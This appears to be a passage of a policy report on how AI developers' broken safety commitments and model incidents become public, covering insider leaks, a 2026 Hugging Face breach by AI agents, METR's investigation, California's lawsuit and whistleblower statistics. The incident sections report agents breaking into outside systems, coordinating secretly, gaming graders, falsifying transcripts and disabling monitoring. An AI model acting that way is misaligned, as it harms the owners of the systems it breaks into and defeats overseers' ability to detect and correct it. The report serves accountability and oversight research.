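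The promise that Meta broke is harder to identify. In the 2023 White House commitments, Meta and the other signatories promised "generally" to work on several broad aims, including protecting children. Allowing a chatbot to flirt with a child plainly goes against that aim. But the commitment did not require or forbid anything specific, and Meta could point to other things it did to protect children.

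Stone's claim about Meta's policies is easier to test, because the policies either prohibited such conversations or allowed them. The approved document allowed some of them. Meta says those passages were mistakes, which is hard to believe because the rules had passed through so many departments, although reviewers sometimes approve long documents without reading every example. The verdict is "disputed", and the comments reviewers left on earlier drafts could resolve the dispute. If they show that a lawyer questioned the passage and a manager kept it, Meta could no longer call it an oversight.

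### What outsiders found without any insider

Some alleged breaches have become public without help from insiders. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and as a precaution treated it as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release violated California's SB 53. It argued that the framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

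The allegation rested on what OpenAI had published, mainly the framework and the report it released with the model. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that had High cyber ability and could also work autonomously for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work that way, and it was confident that it had complied with the law.

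This case is also "disputed", but the dispute is unusually narrow. Both sides agree that OpenAI released the model, how it classified the model and what the framework said, but they disagree about what one requirement means. An insider could help a great deal by providing messages from before the release as evidence of how OpenAI's staff understood the requirement. If staff had assumed that the safeguards were compulsory and then found that they weren't ready, the claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if they had always read the requirement narrowly, though a court might still interpret the text differently.

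Outsiders have also caught missed publications at other developers without a whistleblower's help. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations late.

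### The record so far

| Promise | Evidence, and documents seen | Company's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would give 20% of its secured compute to controlling superintelligent AI | Six anonymous people and Leike's public posts; Kahn cited no budget records | None to Kahn | Probably broken |
| OpenAI would test major new models before release (GPT-4o) | Three anonymous people; the Post cited no test records | It completed the tests in a week and cut no corners | Not shown |
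| A joint committee would approve releases of OpenAI's models (Bing in India) | A second-hand account and public signs of an early test; no committee minutes | Microsoft said the tests began with earlier models | Probably broken |
| A safety board would review new models (GPT-4 Turbo) | Murati's sworn testimony; Sutskever's memo is a court exhibit, but its bearing on this review is unclear | The lawsuit was an attack by a competitor | Not shown |
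| Meta would protect children, and its policies prohibited sexualising them | Meta's internal rules, which Reuters saw and Meta authenticated | The passages were errors, since removed | Disputed |
| OpenAI would follow its published framework (GPT-5.3-Codex) | No insider; OpenAI's own published documents | The wording was ambiguous, and OpenAI complied | Disputed |

Most of these cases concern OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that it breaks more promises than its competitors. Many of its safety researchers left within a few months in 2024, some of them angry, and journalists were already watching the company closely. Musk's lawsuit then produced sworn testimony of a kind that not every other developer has had to give. A company with contented staff and no lawsuit from a co-founder could have broken just as many promises without the public finding out.

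Insiders have been most useful for testing promises about resources and approvals, because they know things outsiders can't see. Researchers know whether they got the chips they asked for, and executives know whether someone told them a review was unnecessary. Their memories can also be checked against records such as compute budgets and committee minutes, though journalists have mostly had to work without these.

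Insiders have also tested what a company claims about its own rules, and a single document can be enough. Readers could understand Meta's chatbot standards without relying on a disgruntled employee's interpretation, and the company could not plausibly deny that the standards existed.

Insiders have had much less success showing whether developers kept promises about quality. GPT-4o's testers could reveal that they had one week, but not that a week was too short, because OpenAI had never promised a particular amount or standard of testing. More witnesses would not have helped much. If the framework had required the Safety Advisory Group to have the results five working days before a launch, for example, one dated email could have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise.

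## How incidents and test results at AI developers became public

When a model breaks into another company's computers, the victim may disclose it before the developer does, whereas a skipped safety review leaves no sign that outsiders could notice. Models from several developers broke into other companies' computers during testing in 2026. The public learned of some break-ins from the developer and of others from the victim or the press, after three days to several months. An older break-in, by a person, took more than a year to become public.

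### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, more than 14 months after the meeting, citing two people familiar with the incident.

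According to the Times, OpenAI's executives kept quiet about the break-in because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. OpenAI had not yet signed the White House commitments, so its silence didn't break them. But knowing about the break-in would have helped anyone judging the company's later promise to protect its models from theft.

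Anyone at the April meeting could have told a reporter about the break-in, but most probably saw no reason to. Departing staff were also signing agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company. The Times published its report about six weeks after OpenAI dropped those terms, which may be a coincidence. After the break-in, at least one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board to argue that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

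### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents for hacking ability. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

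The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged one of the company's own tests, and on 20 July its investigators linked that test to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

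OpenAI published only a day after it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so it might soon have identified the source without help. OpenAI's prompt admission is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about an attack that nobody outside the company had noticed.

OpenAI made more damaging admissions in a technical report on 26 August. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged notes. The team had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

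On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that someone or something had taken control of internal software that the agents used. They took the software offline and tightened the controls. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

About eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the announcement in July. The public learned of the 27 June decision 60 days after it was made. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

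The admission also shows that one team at OpenAI had noticed some of what the agents were doing. This corrects an even harsher press account, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In that account, the agents hack through several systems for two months without anyone realising. The correction arguably makes the company look worse, because it had a warning it could have acted on.

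OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the alert of 5 July didn't know about the message board or its significance, and that the company was still reviewing how that had happened. The members of the team that saw the board in May would know whom they told about it, and the on-call staff would know why they let the test continue. They could settle much of the dispute over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

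If one of the employees had told a regulator about the problem in the first week of June, the regulator would have had about five weeks to act before the attack. But the employee would first have needed to recognise how serious the problem was, and even the staff who responded to an alert on 27 June apparently did not recognise this.

### What developers disclosed afterwards

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. In August, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

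OpenAI's announcement probably prompted the other two companies to make theirs, either by leading them to search their own logs or by making an admission less embarrassing. If Anthropic discovered the April break-ins only in July, its monitoring had missed them, but if it discovered them in April, it kept quiet for three months. Any employee who received the first internal message about the break-ins could use its date to say which happened.

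Google confirmed intrusions involving its Gemini models after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Such a confirmation is valuable because readers no longer have to decide how far to trust the newspaper's sources. But it doesn't show whether Google would have published anything if the Journal hadn't asked.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further incidents, describing six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" in which models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission, according to Mother Jones. On 25 September, it said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including some run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It didn't consider any of this a breach. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the second disclosure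 resulted from a review of the models' behaviour.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Developers rely on such monitoring to discover incidents, so an agent that disables it could reduce the number of incidents the developer can report.

OpenAI had also made a new promise on 16 September to investigate and report "misalignment", meaning behaviour by AI systems that goes against what people intended. Outsiders can count the cases OpenAI publishes, but they can't judge whether it is keeping this promise without also knowing which cases it found but did not publish.

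### What unnamed insiders reported

On 26 September, the day after OpenAI's disclosure about government websites, Axios cited sources who said that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had got around monitors or other safeguards during internal testing. According to Mother Jones's summary of the report, most of the incidents were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm.

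The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an incident. By August, OpenAI had used AI tools to search the records of millions of model runs for misbehaviour. If the sources were counting the results of such searches, tens of thousands of cases could be a small share of all runs, and many might be trivial. A company that searched less carefully would find fewer incidents. An internal list of the incidents sorted by severity would be much more informative, but Axios's sources are only known to have given the total.

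Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of the Journal's story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a rare case in which a press report about a bad test result reflects well on the developer. OpenAI had promised in Seoul not to deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, and it apparently ran the tests and acted on the results.

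Someone checking that promise would still want the test results and the date managers received them. OpenAI may have shelved the model because of its safety framework or for commercial reasons, such as the damage another incident would do to its reputation. The report also concerned the public release, and a developer can withhold a model from the public while its own staff keep using it.

Axios's report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen sources at or close to Anthropic and OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that in some tests the sources had found the systems difficult, and at times impossible, to control. According to Daily Sabah, staff were debating whether the companies should keep their most advanced models for internal use only, and whether they should continue training new ones. Some thought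 they could fix the problems, and others wanted training to stop.

Two dozen sources are unlikely all to have the same grievance, so it is very probable that many people inside these companies were worried. Even if the sources are right about the danger, their worry doesn't show that either company broke a commitment, because the accounts of the report identify no model, test or decision that someone could compare with a company's safety framework.

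Published records support only some of what the unnamed sources said. The sources claimed that unreleased models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI's August report documents models that tried to hide their cheating, but mostly from automated graders, with "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". If later models do deceive people, that is a change since the summer, and only the companies' newer test records could confirm it. Only the sources themselves support the claim that control was sometimes impossible.

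Neither company's published reply denied the report. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Representative Greg Casar responded that the public should hear from these employees directly. A congressional committee that took their testimony under oath could ask for the dates, model names and test results missing from the press accounts.

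The table compares who spoke first in each case, and how long it took.

| Case | First to speak publicly | What the developer did | Time from event to first public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at OpenAI, early 2023 | Unnamed sources through the New York Times, July 2024 | Told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public | More than 14 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July | Admitted responsibility on 21 July | Three days |
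| Break-ins by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | Made the disclosure | At least three months for the earliest |
| Break-ins by Meta's models | Meta, August 2026 | Made the disclosure | Unclear |
| Intrusions by Google's Gemini models | The Wall Street Journal | Confirmed the report | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | OpenAI, 25 September 2026 | Made the disclosure, denied any breach | Unclear |
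| Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation | Unnamed sources through Axios, 26 September 2026 | Had published a few selected cases | Unclear |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026 | Withheld the model | Before the planned October release |
| Loss of control over unreleased models | Unnamed staff through Axios, 24 November 2026 | Replied without denying it | Unclear |

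### What METR's investigators could establish

The evidence about one week of the Hugging Face incident is much better than a company's statement or an anonymous source, because OpenAI let three outside researchers read internal records at its San Francisco offices and talk to its staff. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI invited them for two days, starting on 29 July, and then had them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment for the work.

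The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had used the board to help one another cheat on their tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the unreleased model for nearly all the rest.

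The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. A developer that believed the first explanation might hide its answers better but leave the scoring system as attractive a target as before.

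The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they saw were small tests and easy to spot, and they saw no successful changes to the underlying source of the transcripts. Still, a checker who relies on a test log should ask whether the model under test could have altered it.

#### What lay outside the investigation

OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data coming from the last seven days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI chose 26 June as the first day a model gained administrator access to the internal software, and METR wasn't allowed to check whether it was the first. The investigation therefore didn't cover the sighting in late May.

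On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The public has only OpenAI's account of these events. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this episode was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

METR also could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. The researchers could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI had kept its commitments. Their work would give a regulator very little help in finding out whether managers had ignored a warning.

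The Decoder reports that in late July METR had called for a broader effort, in which developers would log incidents systematically and investigate what drove the models in the most serious ones and how those motives arose during training. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. At OpenAI, METR could not examine the earlier incidents from training, so it could investigate the agents' motives but do little to trace their origins.

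The researchers also had too little time to read all the transcripts, even though they stayed until ten at night, so they used AI to analyse them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis, and Wijk found that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the model. Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days and that they learned some of the main points only on the last day. Their view might have changed again with another week of work.

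OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. In its opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where explicitly noted in the text. A company that wanted to hide something could have done so more easily through the choice of dates.

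Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that AI developers have no special excuse for such limits, since outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that inviting the researchers in had set an important precedent. Both have a point, since METR learned far more than outsiders usually do but depended on the company for its access. METR noted in its report that its work relies on good relationships with companies.

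### California's lawsuit and other official demands

In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Iowa's attorney general joined a coalition of states that pressed OpenAI for more transparency. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

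California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was investigating other incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models as well as the Hugging Face attack. Bonta sued on 16 November.

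The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own August report describes those signs, which supports part of the allegation. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on exactly what it had promised and who knew about the signs when it made those assurances. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also pointed to nearly a decade of warnings by OpenAI about AI-powered cyberattacks. Those warnings are much weaker evidence, because a company can warn about a general danger and still believe its own test environment is secure.

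#### Eighty incidents

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint describes some of the incidents, including one in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

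OpenAI described six instances of concerning behaviour on 16 September and reported more than 80 losses of control to California. Unnamed sources told Axios of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic together. These three public figures could all be accurate, because they count different things. But a reader who had seen only the first might have badly underestimated how often OpenAI's agents escaped its control.

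#### Thin answers

The state complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA (2026), quoting the complaint via the news site CyberScoop, reports that the company responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

If that description is accurate, OpenAI has handed over only material it had already sent outside the company. External letters can show what OpenAI told Hugging Face or a government agency, but they are very unlikely to show what an engineer told a manager in May. However, the description comes from the party that is suing, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. Companies often answer a broad subpoena in stages while their lawyers negotiate its scope, and seven weeks is a short time for that process.

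OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He pointed out that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI hid the attack, but it does not explain why the state's questions about the other incidents remained open.

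Pusateri also objected, in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across the major developers. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures are not evidence that OpenAI kept its own promises.

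The state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Other ways of counting violations could produce a much larger penalty.

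### What insiders added

Insiders who went outside official channels added very little to what the public learned about the Hugging Face attack. The victim revealed the attack, OpenAI gave the dates and described the missed warnings, and METR explained the agents' behaviour using records that OpenAI had agreed to show it. Current staff also answered METR's questions, with their employer's permission.

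Insiders added most to public knowledge when a company had decided not to disclose an incident or had no duty to. No law required OpenAI to announce its 2023 break-in, and after more than a year of silence it probably would never have done so voluntarily. State laws on incident reports cover only a narrow set of events. Unnamed sources also gave the public its first indication that the incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic numbered in the tens of thousands, seven weeks before the state sued over 80 of them.

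Employees also reported on people's judgements, which incident reports tend to leave out. OpenAI's technical report can give the minute at which a security tool raised an alert, but only employees revealed that their colleagues disagreed about whether to go on training new models. That disagreement doesn't prove a breach, but a board member or regulator would want to know about it because it suggests which teams to interview and which test results to ask for.

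Insiders have not supplied documents, at least in public. The Axios reports summarized what people had said, whereas the August report and METR's investigation rested on logs. Some sources probably held back files because copying them is dangerous. Anyone at OpenAI who spoke to Axios in November would have known about the three dismissals in October. Many people at the two companies spoke anyway, which suggests that the dismissals did not silence everyone, though it is impossible to tell how many of those who spoke worked at OpenAI.

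California's investigators evidently think insiders can still help them. Bonta's office already had subpoena power when he sued, but according to the L.A. Times it also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. An OpenAI employee could tell the office which team saw the message board in May, who was on call on 27 June and where the company keeps its list of the 80 incidents.

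## What it means when nobody reports, and how a programme could change that

Insiders have never spoken publicly about most of the safety commitments AI developers have made. The developers may have kept those commitments, or the people who know otherwise may have kept quiet. To judge which is more likely, an outsider needs some idea of the detection rate, the chance that a violation would have come to light by now. Nobody has measured this rate for AI developers, but economists have estimated something similar for corporate fraud.

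### How often insiders reveal fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They drew the cases from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had brought against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004, leaving out small and foreign companies and cases that looked frivolous. They then searched the news coverage, about 800 articles per case. Employees had exposed the fraud in 17% of cases, the media and industry-specific regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in only 7%.

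The study credited only whoever started each exposure. For the energy company Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. The study may have missed employees who secretly tipped off a reporter, so employees' true share could be higher than 17%.

The 17% figure covers only frauds that came out, so it is not the chance that an employee will reveal a fraud. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how many frauds never came out.

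The same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimated that in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients faced new auditors, suspicious investors and reporters looking for the next Enron. They compared how often frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when this scrutiny started, came out at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

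Suppose that 3 in 100 former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, but only 1 in 100 other companies. If both groups were equally prone to fraud, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of it, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. The method fails if Andersen's clients were unusually prone to fraud, but earlier studies had found that they restated their accounts about as often as similar companies with other auditors.

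The best estimate was that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Depending on what counted as fraud, the estimate ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. Almost all of these cases ended in settlements, so they are alleged frauds.

If a third of frauds are discovered and employees reveal 17% of those, then employees reveal about 6% of all frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies used different samples and definitions. It also leaves out employees who would have spoken if someone else hadn't revealed the fraud first. But it is a better starting point than a third for judging what insiders' silence means. Auditors, industry regulators and analysts found many of the other frauds, and far fewer such people monitor AI safety commitments.

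Employees look much more useful in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of fraud examiners by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they uncovered roughly 24% of the cases.

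These were mostly cases of people stealing from or cheating their own employer, with a median loss of $104,000. Reporting a colleague's theft helps the company, whereas an employee who reports that the company skipped a safety test is accusing the people who set their pay. When whistleblowers in the survey didn't use a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor, which works badly if the supervisor took part in the decision. The survey also includes only frauds that somebody detected, so it has the same problem as the 17%.

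ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. Some of that difference may come from better management, since an organisation that sets up a hotline probably also checks its accounts more carefully.

### What rewards have achieved

The best evidence that money makes employees more likely to come forward comes from health care. The US government pays for much of the country's health care, and a federal law entitles people who reveal fraud against the government to between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. Dinesh Thakur received his $49 million from the Ranbaxy case under this law. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between industries. In their sample, whistleblowers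 who won cases under the law received an average of $46.7 million.

Legal protection alone did less. In 2002, Congress strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at public companies, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect. Their data end in 2004, though, which left little time for an effect to appear.

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. From the programme's start in 2012 to mid-2025, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, up from $60 million to 48 people the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

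Those awards rose while the number of SEC enforcement actions fell. The SEC brought 348 actions in fiscal 2026, compared with 456 in 2025 and 784 in 2023. An award comes at the end of a case, often long after the tip, so a year of high awards is weak evidence of how many violations the SEC is catching now.

The number of tips is an even worse measure. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC also refused awards to 275 people and banned five from the programme under a rule that lets it ban anyone who files three or more frivolous claims. Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is now causing a surge of tips. A regulator that offered rewards for reports about AI developers would need enough staff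 to find the good ones.

None of these figures can establish that rewards deter fraud. A reward could raise the number of known frauds by making employees report more, but it could also lower that number by deterring companies from committing fraud, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, a researcher would need to estimate how much fraud stayed hidden before and after the reward began, which is much harder than counting known cases.

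The SEC's terms would work badly for AI safety commitments in California. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single breach could never exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, the whistleblower would get at most $300,000, much less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. A reward large enough to matter to someone in his position would require either a fixed sum or much larger penalties.

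The SEC also adjusts awards according to how the whistleblower behaved. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It can pay more to someone who first reported the problem inside the company. Similar rules would suit AI developers, where an early report is much more useful than a late one and the person who skipped a test may be the best witness to what happened.

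### How much silence should reassure anyone

Suppose developers have made 1,000 safety commitments, of which they have kept 700 and broken 300. For each kept commitment, there is a 1% chance that somebody wrongly reports a breach. These figures are invented to show how much depends on the detection rate.

If insiders or others report a third of breaches, 100 of the 300 broken promises come to light and 200 don't. Of the 700 kept promises, seven attract a false report, leaving 693 with none. In total, 893 promises draw no report, and 200 of those were broken. An outsider who hears nothing about a particular promise can therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it was broken from 30% to about 22%.

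| Detection rate | Broken promises nobody reports | Kept promises nobody reports | Chance of a breach, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 282 | 693 | 29% |
| One third | 200 | 693 | 22% |
| 90% | 30 | 693 | 4% |

If whistleblowers exposed 90% of breaches, silence would be very good evidence that the developer kept its promise. But employees expose only roughly 6% of corporate frauds, and at that rate silence is almost no evidence, so a regulator who thought a breach fairly likely before should still think so.

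Reports are much more informative than silence. At a detection rate of one third, there are 100 true reports and seven false ones, so an unchecked report has a 93% chance of being right. At a rate of 6%, there are 18 true reports and still seven false ones, so the chance falls to 72%. Checking a disclosure therefore matters more where insiders rarely speak, because a larger share of the reports are false.

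A lack of reports also becomes stronger evidence as time passes. Most frauds in the survey of examiners had gone on for about a year before anyone caught them, so a week without reports after a model's release is hardly any evidence that the developer kept its commitments.

The meaning of an absence of reports also depends on who is observing it. California's attorney general may have many complaints about a developer while journalists have heard nothing, because covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests. It is somewhat more reassuring if the attorney general hasn't received any complaints either, and a board member who can see the reports from the company's internal channel knows even more.

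### What sets the detection rate

The detection rate depends mainly on how many people know about a violation and how likely each of them is to disclose it. Grimes (2016) turned this into a formula in a study of how long conspiracies could stay secret. If N people know a secret and each discloses it with probability p in any year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

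The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one of them talks, and the exponential extends this over t years.

Suppose all 287 of GPT-4's credited contributors have known about a violation for two years. Grimes's estimate of p was about 0.000004, or one disclosure a year for every 250,000 people who know a secret. With that value, the chance of disclosure is only about 0.2%. The chance is 39% if p is 0.001 and 85% if p is 0.01.

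| People who know | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 6% | 41% |
| 287 | 0.2% | 39% | 85% |

So the formula can support almost any conclusion. Silence can reassure us that no widely known violation has occurred if one AI researcher in a hundred would speak up each year, but not if only one in a thousand would. There is no good evidence for either number.

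The formula also treats the yearly chance of disclosure as a rate, so it can never give more than 86% over two years, however many people know. Treating each year for each person as a separate chance of disclosure, as 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), gives 0.2%, 44% and 99.7% for the 287 contributors. The two versions nearly agree when disclosure is unlikely, which is probably the usual case.

The choice of N is a much bigger problem, because few of the 287 would have known of any particular breach. OpenAI listed only 85 of them as core contributors. If three managers know, and each has a 1% chance of disclosing per year, the chance that at least one discloses within two years is about 6%. Two years without a disclosure would then lower the estimated probability of a breach only from 30% to 29%.

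People at the same company also don't decide independently whether to disclose, because they share managers and lawyers and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone at a company is too frightened to talk, and that otherwise each of the 287 has a 2% chance of disclosing per year. The average is still 1%, but the chance of disclosure within two years is about 43% instead of 85%. One person who speaks publicly may also encourage others to do so.

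Grimes's estimate has the same weakness as collections of famous whistleblowers. He derived it from secrets that people had exposed, so it leaves out those that nobody ever revealed, and the true p could be even lower. But the people in his sample weren't AI researchers. Some AI researchers joined their companies because they worried about the dangers, and they may be more willing to speak than most people. Using a single p also obscures a large difference between violations. An employee who would never risk a career over a report that was three days late might do so at once over a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

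### A programme that asks everyone

Much of the formal whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues propose for international agreements could also work for a regulator and a single developer, if the law required it or the developer agreed. It would affect both numbers in the formula by making it easier for employees to speak and helping more of them recognise a violation.

The central idea is that all relevant employees visit the inspectors regularly, in person, in a building the inspectors control, so nobody has to volunteer. If every member of an evaluation team spends 30 minutes with a regulator each quarter, the company learns nothing from any one member's visit. Baker and colleagues suggest making all the visits the same length, so that an employee with a lot to say doesn't stand out. Unlike encrypted messaging, meeting in person also protects employees if a company or a state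 is watching their screens or has put spyware on their computers.

This would take little staff time. If 1,000 employees each spent half an hour with the regulator four times a year, the developer would lose 2,000 hours of work, about one person's working year. It would be less practical for the largest suppliers. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, so the inspectors would have to choose the most relevant people and accept that they would miss some. Employees who aren't being watched closely could still use ordinary anonymous channels online.

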